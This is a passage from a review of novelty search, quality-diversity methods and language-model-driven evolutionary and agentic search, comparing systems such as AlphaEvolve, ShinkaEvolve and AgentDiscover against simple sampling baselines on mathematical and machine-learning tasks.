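| Task | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | Solved in all 40, after 18,274 tests on average | Solved in all 40, after 56,334 tests on average | Solved in 21 |
| Hard maze, 40 runs | Solved in 39, after 35,109 tests on average | Solved in 3 | Solved in 4 |
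| Hard maze with two walls removed, 100 runs | Solved in 5 | Solved in 2 | Not tried |
| Two-legged walking, 50 runs | 4.04 metres on average | 2.88 metres on average | Not tried |

(The same paper later reports 4 successes for objective-based search in the hard maze, instead of 3.) So in the hard maze, aiming for the goal was no better than picking parents at random.

The walking task was harder, because a two-legged robot falls over unless it learns to balance and swing its legs in rhythm. The network's only input was whether each foot was touching the ground. The objective-based runs rewarded the distance covered in 15 simulated seconds, while novelty search rewarded differences in the robot's position at each second. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall a long way forwards and penalises those that start to swing their legs but topple over. Novelty search soon exhausts the different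 ways to fall, after which only other behaviours count as new. It found rhythmic gaits in 80% of its runs, and its best robot walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best from the objective-based runs.

These results are strong evidence against the particular objectives that Lehman and Stanley used. Straight-line distance is a poor guide to a maze, and anyone who could see the map would write a better objective. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, put invisible waypoints along the correct route and rewarded robots for passing them. Over 30 runs on the hard maze, this search needed 26,954 tests on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search. On the medium maze, it needed 22,594 and novelty search needed 22,116. A good objective therefore did about as well as no objective, and the main advantage of novelty search was that the experimenter didn't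 need to know the route.

That saving depends heavily on the surroundings. When two walls were removed from the maze, robots could wander into a large empty area where every spot was new. Novelty search went from solving the maze in nearly every run to solving it in one run in twenty, which was not significantly better than the objective-based search. Research is more like the open maze than the closed one, because there are always new results to find, whether or not they are useful. The plant scientist from the first section, for example, could keep getting measurably new results by watering her seedlings with a different brand of tea every week.

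### Who decides what counts as different

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure has to capture the kinds of behaviour one hopes to distinguish. Recording where the robot stops happens to suit a task whose goal is a place. They tested several other measures on the enclosed hard maze. Recording the robot's position at 200 moments, a behaviour space of 400 dimensions, did not significantly harm performance. Dividing the floor into a four-by-four grid and treating all robots in a square as identical raised the average to 117,107 tests, about three times as many as when recording where the robot stops.

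Novelty search performed worst when it described each robot by its distance from the goal, solving the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. With this measure, a robot in a dead end and a robot on the correct route count as the same if they are equally far from the goal, so once the search has found the dead end it may overlook the route.

Kistemaker and Whiteson gave a more exact account of this problem. They proposed that two candidates can safely count as the same when their descendants have the same chances of reaching each level of success. Nobody can calculate those chances for a realistic problem, and they point out that anyone who could would not need to search. In practice, the experimenter guesses. Kistemaker and Whiteson say that the guess requires knowing which features of behaviour affect success, though not how they affect it. This is less than one needs to know to write a good objective,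 but the experimenter is still supplying knowledge about where to look, as part of the formulation, before the search starts.

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, list the measurements that earlier experimenters had chosen. For robots sharing a charging station, these included how many survived and how much energy they had. For keep-away football, they included the number and length of passes. Gomes and colleagues warn that choosing measurements by intuition can bias the search, because the experimenter may not know beforehand which behaviours matter. They also cite several experiments in which novelty search performed poorly because the behaviour space was vast or contained measurements unrelated to the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical paper, makes the stronger claim that exploration, diversity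 and final reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

Some researchers have tried to automate the choice of measurements. Gomes and colleagues generated them from a formal description of the robots and their surroundings, and did about as well as with hand-picked ones in three group tasks. But the experimenter still wrote the description, and the method could weight each measurement by how much it revealed about success at the task. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to compress the robot's sensor recordings and used the compressed version as the behaviour space. Their system performed about as well as existing ones while using much less prior information. It also optimised any reward it found, so people were still supplying an objective.

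People also decide when a run has succeeded. In the maze experiments, a robot succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal. A program checked every robot for this, but the result did not affect selection. Without that check, novelty search would continue after solving the maze, because it treats the goal like any other location.

### Where novelty search ends up

Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty search*, use a mathematical model to argue that novelty search eventually covers a bounded behaviour space evenly, as if it were drawing behaviours uniformly at random. They checked the model on a standard novelty search experiment. This even coverage is useful because nobody can draw behaviours directly. The search can only alter the programs, and random programs tend to do the same few things.

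However, the cost of covering all the regions evenly rises quickly with the number of measurements. If each measurement has ten distinguishable levels, two measurements give 100 regions and eight give 100 million. A search that samples the regions evenly needs, on average, about as many tests as there are regions to hit a particular one. At 100 seconds of processor time per test, 100 million tests take about 2.8 million CPU hours, or roughly $140,000 at 5 cents an hour. At $1 million per test, just 100 tests would cost $100 million.

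*BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) reports that most behaviour spaces in published work have fewer than eight dimensions. The 400-dimensional maze seems to contradict this arithmetic, but Lehman and Stanley suggest that the search succeeds there because NEAT starts with small networks. These can produce only fairly simple, regular paths, so the search tries those long before the chaotic ones that fill most of the space. Large spaces also need a large archive, because if the archive is too small, the search loses its record of earlier behaviours and keeps returning to them.

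Besides covering the behaviour space, novelty search finds candidates that are good starting points for further search. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that, long after the search has reached the edges of the space, it keeps favouring candidates whose altered copies spread widely and evenly across it. A search that had covered every kind of experiment once might therefore be well placed to pursue any of them, but someone would still have to choose which one to pursue.

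A vast space takes less effort to search if most of it is ruled out. In minimal-criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, a candidate that fails some basic requirement gets a novelty score of zero. The idea comes from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to survive and reproduce. In two maze tasks, this version succeeded more consistently than either plain novelty search or objective-based search. However, a suitable requirement can be hard to find, and sometimes the experimenter has to evolve a starting candidate that meets it. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) goes further by letting mazes and robots evolve together. It needs no behaviour measure or archive, and a single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes along with robots that could solve them. The experimenter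 still has to set the requirement, but this takes much less foresight than setting a target.

### Picbreeder

Stanley and his colleagues most often cite evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people do the selecting. A visitor sees 15 images, picks the most appealing ones, and gets a new set bred from them. Each image comes from a small network of mathematical functions that converts each point's position and distance from the centre into a shade of grey. NEAT alters the network between rounds. Visitors can publish an image for others to continue breeding, so many people can contribute to one line of descent. By May 2012 the site had over 8,000 published images, including a recognisable skull, a butterfly and a car, which had taken 74, 90 and 106 generations respectively.

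The site had no overall target, and the ancestors of the skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) describes an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used six of the published images as targets. They kept NEAT and the same kind of network, but replaced the visitors with a program that compared each image with the target, pixel by pixel. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

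| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful copies were more complex than they needed to be. Those of the simplest image used about 23 connections on average, while the original had 5. Woolley attributes this to the search for resemblance, which fixes one patch of the picture at a time and adds to the network each time.

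He also answers two obvious objections. NEAT can produce a skull, because it had already done so. A better way of comparing images wouldn't help, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate comparison would make the search even more likely to reject them.

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, acknowledge that the interpretation of this result is controversial. The controversy is justified because they chose the targets after Picbreeder had found them. Breeding one of those images again is like trying to shuffle a pack of cards into the same order twice. Woolley says that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, but he argues that evolution never produced the same organism twice either, and that Picbreeder's real achievement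 is a steady supply of interesting images. That is a fair defence of Picbreeder, but it means that the visitors had to find something interesting, while the program had the different task of finding one particular skull.

The experiment also tests a very simple way of pursuing a goal, which is to keep whatever looks most like the target. Someone choosing with a goal in mind will often pick a step that looks nothing like the goal. For example, a person who wants to sail round the world may start by learning to weld. The failure to re-evolve the skull shows that resemblance is a bad guide to intermediate steps, but it leaves open whether someone who could foresee some of those steps would do better.

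Picbreeder is some evidence against the idea that search can do without taste, because a person picked the parents in every one of the skull's 74 generations. Those people weren't aiming for a skull, but they were judging what was interesting. Woolley and Stanley didn't replace the visitors with novelty search or random selection, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of having no target from the benefit of having people choose.

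### Adding a person to novelty search

Woolley and Stanley's 2014 experiment with the mazes comes closer to separating them. A person saw 12 robots' paths on a screen, selected the promising ones, and pressed one of three buttons. The first bred a single new generation. The second ran a short novelty search from the selected robots and returned the most unusual results. The third optimised the selected robots for closeness to the goal. Six people who knew the field, none of them an author, produced 30 solutions for each maze.

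On the hard maze, people with the novelty button needed 7,481 tests on average, less than a quarter of what novelty search needed alone. People who had the same screen without the button needed 24,447 tests and made about 1,180 choices per solution, compared with 32 for those who had it. So human selection and novelty search each helped a good deal, but they worked much better together. A solution took under seven minutes with a person involved, and about three and a half times as long with novelty search alone.

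The people could see the whole maze, which the search could not. Woolley and Stanley used the waypoint runs partly to check this advantage, and those runs were much slower than the people. They argue that the viewers noticed things that are hard to write into a score, such as whether a path was smooth or had a pointless loop. Still, a maze seen from above is about the most favourable case for human judgement. Nobody has an overhead view of a research field, so an expert choosing between unfamiliar directions might save far fewer tests. Even a small reduction would be valuable, though, if each test took a month, whereas these simulations ran by the thousand within minutes.

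### MAP-Elites, the compromise

Novelty search has no mechanism for improving a solution once it has found it. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing promising results to an ordinary optimiser, and Paolo and colleagues note that novelty search on its own tends to produce poorly performing solutions. Researchers responded with quality-diversity methods, which reward both difference and performance. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

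MAP-Elites divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps one candidate per cell. In each round it picks a parent from an occupied cell, alters it, tests the result, and works out which cell the new candidate belongs in. The new candidate goes into that cell if the cell is empty, or replaces the current candidate if it scores higher. The result is a map of the best solution found for each kind of behaviour.

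For the 26 circles, the grid's axes might be how staggered the rows are and how much the circles vary in size. The five-by-five packing with one row slid sideways scores lower than the unshifted version, but it would compete only with equally staggered packings, so it could survive and lead to a better one. This has the same drawback as novelty search, because anyone who thinks to measure staggering has already half guessed that hexagonal patterns matter. Each added measurement also multiplies the number of cells, so a simple grid can use only a few measurements.

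AlphaEvolve borrowed this idea for its archive. The score still decides which candidate wins each cell, and diversity only protects weaker candidates for a while, so AlphaEvolve's results are not evidence that search can do without an objective. ShinkaEvolve rewards difference more directly. It compares each new program with those in its archive and discards near copies before testing them. Lange and colleagues present this filter as one of three features that let the system work with few samples. The filter is useful even if the rejected program would have scored well, because a language model often proposes the same thing twice and testing it again wastes a test. Diversity here saves tests on a fixed problem, which is a much more modest role than choosing the problem.

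### The case against objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011) draw a far broader conclusion in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, which they later presented to general readers in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that most ambitious goals give no guidance on how to reach them, because the steps that lead to a great discovery rarely resemble it, just as flatworms don't resemble their human descendants. A score based on closeness to the goal therefore rewards the wrong steps, and it becomes less useful as the goal becomes more ambitious. On this view, a search will achieve more by collecting things that are new or interesting and seeing where they lead.

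They offer other support besides the maze and the skull. Novelty search also beat objective-based search across a wide variety of randomly generated mazes, so the result doesn't depend on the layout of one maze. Natural evolution has no final organism as its goal. Selection for fast reproduction can hardly explain why large animals exist, since they reproduce more slowly than bacteria. Mathematics, art and technology have no single agreed goal either.

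Lehman and Stanley describe human culture, the last example, as driven by many different and conflicting individual goals. A field can lack a shared objective even when everyone in it has their own. This supports letting many people pursue different aims rather than having a central committee pick one aim for everybody. It gives little support to a search in which nobody chooses what to pursue.

People have also reached many ambitious goals by aiming at them. The Apollo programme set out to land on the Moon and did so within a decade, and the campaign to eradicate smallpox succeeded. A defender of the thesis can answer that rockets and vaccines already existed, so these goals were only a few steps away. That may be right, but then its defenders need a way to tell in advance which goals are close enough to aim for. Without one, they can call any goal unambitious once someone has reached it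 on purpose. Judging how close a goal is before pursuing it is a large part of what people mean by research taste.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would fail to solve it in a reasonable time, so the hardest problems are deceptive almost by definition. They cite Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch result to show that no method can overcome deception in general. That result also applies to novelty search, which outperforms search with an objective only when the behaviour space suits the problem.

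Lehman and Stanley make more modest claims about the algorithm than about the thesis. They warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than objective-based search, and they say it is far less creative than natural evolution. They also describe a limit that matters a great deal for research. In the maze, novelty search can keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places indefinitely. Each result is new, and reaching that exact spot could even count as a skill, but a person watching would soon lose interest. Lehman and Stanley left the problem of distinguishing new results from interesting ones to future work, and some later systems use a language model to judge which novelties are worth keeping.

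## Controlled comparisons with simple sampling and with agents that steer

Selection, the language model and the people who set up the problem may each have contributed to what AlphaEvolve and similar systems have found. To separate selection's contribution from the others, researchers can run two searches with the same language model, problem, prompt and budget, but use selection in only one. Other researchers have replaced the fixed selection rule with an agent that decides what to try next.

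### Sampling without selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler searches. Independent sampling sends the language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling has the model write 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and has the model write 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing. Neither search favours high-scoring programs as parents. Both use scores to choose the final program, and in sequential sampling the scores in the prompt also show the model which of its three examples did best.

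In the test, each search had $20 of language-model use for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. All the searches used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained almost no expert advice. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations on that budget. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows the six problems on which the results differed most.

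| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| 11 points in a triangle, spread so that no three form a very small triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
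| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three, so neither was clearly better. That is surprising, because ShinkaEvolve has an archive, islands, a novelty filter and dozens of settings, while sequential sampling fits in one file. Gideoni and colleagues never drew more than 2,000 independent programs for a problem, and picking the best of 2,000 adds at most 11 bits of information. Nearly everything in those winning programs therefore came from Gemini and from how people had set up the problem.

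The simple searches also did well on other kinds of task. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per search, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, each limited to 24 hours, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, and independent sampling beat it on two. First attempts at the competitions almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both simple searches. Learning from earlier attempts seems to matter more when a single attempt rarely works.

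ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, and luck plays a large part in these searches. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found their record cap set in eight dimensions, so someone who ran it once would probably have concluded that it didn't work. The models also date from 2025, and $20 is a small budget, although it is more than the roughly $12 that Lange and colleagues spent on their circle-packing run.

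The sphere problem provides the strongest evidence against simple sampling. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while both simple searches stopped at 438. Language models usually start by building such an arrangement from scratch rather than extending a known one, so a search that improves its solutions step by step should have an advantage. But ShinkaEvolve also works this way, and it reached only 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so we can't attribute its lead to selection alone.

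Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's selection more directly by switching off one component at a time, on kissing numbers (the sphere problem) and on faster matrix multiplication. The version without evolution, which kept giving the language model the same starting program, did worse than the full system. So did versions with less background in the prompt or only a small language model. Repeated selection therefore probably helps on some hard problems with a large budget. Gideoni and colleagues found little sign of this benefit on the smaller budgets that most users can afford.

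### What people put in before the search starts

The prompt can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle puzzle gives advice about corners, edges, mixed layouts and suitable optimisation routines. With that prompt, all three runs of ShinkaEvolve reached the total that Lange and colleagues had reported. When Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with a prompt that only described the task, one run out of three did.

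Six runs are too few to prove much. If four of the six were going to succeed whatever the prompt, all three runs with the expert prompt would be among those four by chance one time in five. But the expert prompt also made the simple searches worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct errors their own system tends to make. Independent sampling did match ShinkaEvolve's total within 1,000 programs when it was given a function that calculates the best radii exactly. When each system uses its own prompt, differences in their results may therefore come from the prompts.

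Changing the formulation had a larger effect than changing the search. One of the nine problems concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For even functions where neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, the product A(f)·A(f̂) can't fall below some constant C, and the problem is to determine how large C is. The product for any such f is an upper limit on C, so the goal of the search is to find a function that makes the product small.

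Mathematicians had narrowed the search to functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π)·x,

where the H's are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so only the coefficients α remain to be chosen. The mathematicians had reached a limit of 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple searches all improved it to 0.3521 and no further.

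Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation themselves, extending the sum to α₇ and rescaling the polynomials because the originals caused numerical errors at high orders. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple searches reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as the one from search alone. A restrictive formulation can also lower the results of all three methods. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, the methods all stopped at the same total, well below what they can reach without the limit.

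This is good evidence that the formulation determined the best result attainable on this problem, and that people chose it. It is weaker evidence that only people could have chosen it. Adding more terms to a sum is a natural thing to try, and a strong language model might well suggest it if asked. Gideoni and colleagues didn't test this. They only note that existing systems keep the formulation fixed and that changing it is a promising direction for future systems.

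### When the score is noisy

Gideoni and colleagues also compared three searches on a task with noisy scores. The candidates were agent designs, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The designs answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using a small model (GPT-4.1-nano) and at most ten calls per question. The three searches were ShinkaEvolve, the older system ADAS, and independent sampling of 50 designs.

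Each search scored its designs three times each on the 30 questions of the 2024 competition and picked a winner. On the 2025 questions, every winner's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. All of them did worse than a design that needs no search, in which the model answers each question five or ten times and the most common answer is used. That design lost only about 5 points between the two years, so harder questions explain only part of the drop. When Gideoni and colleagues rescored the winners ten times each on the 2024 questions, their accuracy was lower than the searches had reported. In this rescoring, ShinkaEvolve's winner and the one from independent sampling were about equally accurate.

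This is an example of the optimizer's curse, since each search had selected designs for lucky scores as well as for quality. Testing every design enough to bring the standard deviation of its score down to half a percentage point would take over 60 attempts at each question, at more than 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead tested all the designs briefly and then retested the most promising fifth. With this change, independent sampling found a design about as good as the majority vote over ten answers. Improving the testing procedure helped more here than improving the search, and the rule for retesting required no judgement about the designs.

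### How elaborate the selection needs to be

Gideoni and colleagues removed selection by score, whereas Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) kept it and varied its complexity in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. Their baseline always alters the best program found so far. They added the parts of OpenEvolve one by one, including a larger archive, occasional draws from all earlier programs, MAP-Elites and islands. They did the same with the tree search from another system, TTT-Discover, for 30 search loops in all. They tested these loops with four open models on three mathematical problems, including the circle problem. For each pairing of model and problem, they ran the baseline 30 or 100 times and each alternative five times, using more than 3.1 million language-model samples in total.

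None of the loops reliably beat the baseline. The best one altered the top program four times out of five and a random earlier program the rest of the time, but its advantage was no longer significant after Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of loops they tried. The full OpenEvolve recipe came last. The models were fairly small, at 3 to 120 billion parameters, and five runs can miss a modest improvement. Still, this is the largest test of these components, and it gives no reason to think that islands and MAP-Elites are generally worth their complexity.

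A much simpler mechanism, stopping weak runs early, did help. In 11 of the 12 pairings, a run's score at the halfway point predicted its final rank with a correlation above 0.7. Gupta and colleagues therefore simulated starting 12 runs with different loops and keeping the best five after a quarter of the run, two at the halfway point and one after three quarters. This uses as much computation as five full runs. The average final score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the baseline. The gain is small, but deciding which line of work to drop usually takes experimental taste, and a rule that uses no knowledge of the problem can make that decision as long as unfinished work already has a meaningful score.

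### Proofs that either pass or fail

Unfinished proofs don't have such a score. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step of a proof but only reports whether the proof is complete and correct. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes two main agents, built at Google DeepMind, that write Lean proofs. The basic agent runs several copies of a language model that don't share their work. Each copy drafts a proof, reads the error messages, revises the draft and leaves notes for its next attempt. The full agent adds AlphaProof, a specialised system for filling gaps in proofs, and an evolutionary search over a shared archive of partial proofs.

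Evolutionary search requires a way to tell which partial proofs are better, so the researchers added a cheaper language model as a judge to compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. They turned these comparisons into ratings, which the search used to choose which partial proofs to continue.

The full agent ran on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on those nine, and it solved them all but cost more on the harder ones. Gideoni and colleagues cite this as a sign that their conclusion holds at larger budgets. The result suggests that a strong model with good feedback can solve such problems without evolution. Evolution may make the solutions cheaper, but the saving could also have come from AlphaProof, which the basic agent lacked.

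The comparison is biased in the other direction too. The researchers chose the nine problems because the full agent had solved them, so the test could identify problems that the basic agent failed on, but not ones that only it could solve. The basic agent also does much more than plain sampling, since each copy works on its own proof for many rounds.

The judge sometimes gave high ratings to partial proofs that looked nearly finished but had made no progress. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated partial proofs for a sample of the unsolved problems. Many had moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words. Others relied on "known" results that didn't exist. Lean never accepted these proofs as complete, so the bad ratings wasted effort but didn't produce false theorems.

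### Research ideas tested on real hardware

Most of the problems so far take little computation to test. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI research itself, where each test is a training run. They asked language models for research ideas in plain English, had a model turn each idea into code, and ran the code on graphics processors (GPUs). In one task, the ideas had to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. In the other, they had to improve GRPO, the method used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

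Their evolutionary search began with a batch of fresh ideas. In each later round, it asked for some variations that combined ideas which had beaten the starting code, and for some completely new ideas. The balance shifted towards variations over time. Within ten rounds, the search produced these results:

| Task | Starting code | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy after training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
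| Time to train the small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results for the two tasks come from very different groups. The result for the first task is the best solution by a student in a Stanford course, who had the same time limit for training. The result for the second is the record on a public leaderboard where specialists have competed to shorten the training time. The search comfortably beat the starting code in both tasks, but it was still far behind the specialists on the second.

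Si and colleagues also compared the search with independent sampling, using GPT-5 on the second task. The two performed about equally well after the first batch of 80 ideas, but the search was clearly ahead after 160 and 240. This is the opposite of what Gideoni and colleagues found on several of their mathematical problems, but it fits their machine-learning competitions, where independent sampling also did badly. In the search, unlike in sampling, the language model saw earlier results, and ideas that beat the starting code got more attention. The comparison can't show whether selection or seeing the results made the difference. It was also a single comparison with one model.

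Testing an idea in the second task took eight GPUs 25 minutes, or about 3.3 GPU hours. A full search with 800 ideas would take nearly 2,700 GPU hours, which costs a little over $5,000 at $2 an hour. Halving the number of ideas would save more than most of the mathematical searches cost in total. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas in further rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon levelled off.

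Si and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring ideas more often. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, for dozens of rounds. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The model had learned to suggest simple changes that nearly always worked. At the start of training on the other task, 51 of its 128 ideas were versions of the same two tricks, and by the end 119 were. Its reasoning also got shorter, probably because longer reasoning led to complicated ideas, which failed to run more often.

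For research, one excellent idea matters more than a good average, so this kind of training can reward the wrong behavior. Evolution avoided the problem partly because the model was repeatedly told to propose ideas unlike the earlier ones. However, the two methods used different language models, so the experiment doesn't show that evolution is better in general. Si and colleagues also note that they didn't test whether the winning ideas work for larger models or other data. The search found good changes to two small training runs, but someone would still have to judge which are worth trying on a large one.

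### Agents that choose the next experiment

In all these systems, a fixed rule determines which earlier work the language model sees. Stronger models can choose this themselves, which is closer to how a scientist works. Such an agent is goal-directed on a small scale, because it picks experiments based on where it expects them to lead, though people still define the problem and how results are scored.

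*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) gave a coding agent a database of all earlier attempts and let it decide what to look up, test and submit. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) split the work between an Advisor, which reads a summary of all the results and assigns experiments, and several Workers, which run them. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) made an agent follow the scientific method by writing a hypothesis, making a numerical prediction and explaining each result.

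| Source | Tasks | Compared with | Budget | Result | Better than plain sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farahbakhsh and colleagues | 24, including fast code for processors, programming contests and mathematical bounds | Published results and up to four other systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve | $10 to $200 per task, or 100 submitted candidates | Best or joint best on 23 | Not tested in the main comparisons |
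| Zhang and colleagues | 9, including large programming projects and fast code for processors | Three other systems, two of them run by agents | 200 million to 1 billion tokens per task | Best on all 9 | Not tested |
| Smith | Finding patterns in DNA | Fresh single attempts by the same model | 15 rounds per run | 0.79 for the full method, 0.85 for the best of 15 single attempts, 0.89 for a minimal loop | Full method: no. Minimal loop: yes, but not on new data |

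(A token is a piece of text, on average a bit shorter than a word.)

AgentDiscover beat three other systems on a hiring exercise that Anthropic published, in which the task is to make a small program run in as few steps as possible on a simulated processor. With $100 of model use, AgentDiscover got the program down to 960 steps. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which evolves its own selection rule, got it down to between 1,098 and 1,187 steps for the same price. This doesn't show that an agent beats plain sampling, because OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve failed to beat simple methods in the comparisons by Gupta and by Gideoni. Each result also comes from a single run.

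Letting an agent steer isn't enough by itself, either. CORAL, another system in which agents run the search, needed more steps than EvoX on the same exercise at every budget. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to better memory management, since AgentDiscover regularly replaces its agent with a fresh one that can consult the database. On 11 of the tasks, each system could submit at most 100 candidates, which probably favours AgentDiscover because its agent can run its own experiments before submitting.

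One of the smaller experiments tested the value of advice by copying 15 partly finished searches. In each copy, a stronger model read the record of the search so far and wrote guidance for the next agent. Agents with guidance beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of cases, compared with 33% for those without. The guided search finished ahead in 10 of the 15 pairs and behind in 3. The searching model was the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the adviser was the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from reading the search record.

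Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same model for the Advisor and the Workers. They ran the Anthropic exercise three times per system, with a billion tokens each. Their system averaged 1,112 steps, against 1,276 for the next best, and all of its runs beat every rival run. They also saved the state of a search and continued it with and without the Advisor's assignments, three times each. On the exercise, searches without assignments made 10% less progress from one starting point and 46% less from another. On a project to rewrite a software library in a lower-level language, they made 84% and 53% less progress.

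This is the best evidence here that steering helps, but the help may not involve much foresight. Workers without assignments kept building the same features, and much of the Advisor's contribution may be preventing this duplication. A simple rule against duplicates, like ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter, might give some of the same benefit. The Workers without assignments were still capable agents choosing their own next steps, so the experiment compares central steering with local steering rather than with no steering.

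### Steering against plain sampling

Smith made the missing comparison on the task of writing a program that finds short DNA patterns where particular proteins attach. The agent's program had an average score of 0.842 on 132 real datasets, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result alone did not show that the scientific method was responsible, so Smith tested the method with parts removed, after publicly registering the plan and predicting that removing any part would not improve the results.

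That prediction was wrong. Each of the ten versions of the agent was run ten times for 15 rounds and compared with the best of 15 fresh single attempts by the same model, GLM-4.7. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat single attempts that used the prompt without the scientific method. The full method did worse than the single attempts while using seven to eight times as many tokens. In the versions that predicted their scores, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. The misses were usually too optimistic, and the predictions didn't improve with practice.

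The best version's prompt contained almost nothing except the problem, how to run the evaluator and the last attempt. On the 15 artificial datasets used for the search, this version clearly beat the single attempts. On 53 real datasets that it hadn't seen, the advantage disappeared. The best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best single attempt and 0.877 for the best program from the full method. In one run of another version, the score on the real data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while the score on the artificial data kept improving.

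Smith's experiment shows that an agent can follow every step of a procedure for choosing experiments carefully and gain nothing from it. Smith concludes that such agents only sample, select and recombine what the model already knows, which is too broad a conclusion from one model on one task. GLM-4.7 may lack the judgement that the procedure was meant to draw out, in which case a stronger model could gain more from the same steps.

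Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested stronger agents against sampling with a neat piece of mathematics. Suppose one search makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first search wins with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, which chess players use to turn winning chances into ratings, this is a lead of

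400 · log₁₀(n/m) points.

Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore adds 400 points on any problem. An agent that learns from its own work should gain more than that each time its budget grows tenfold.

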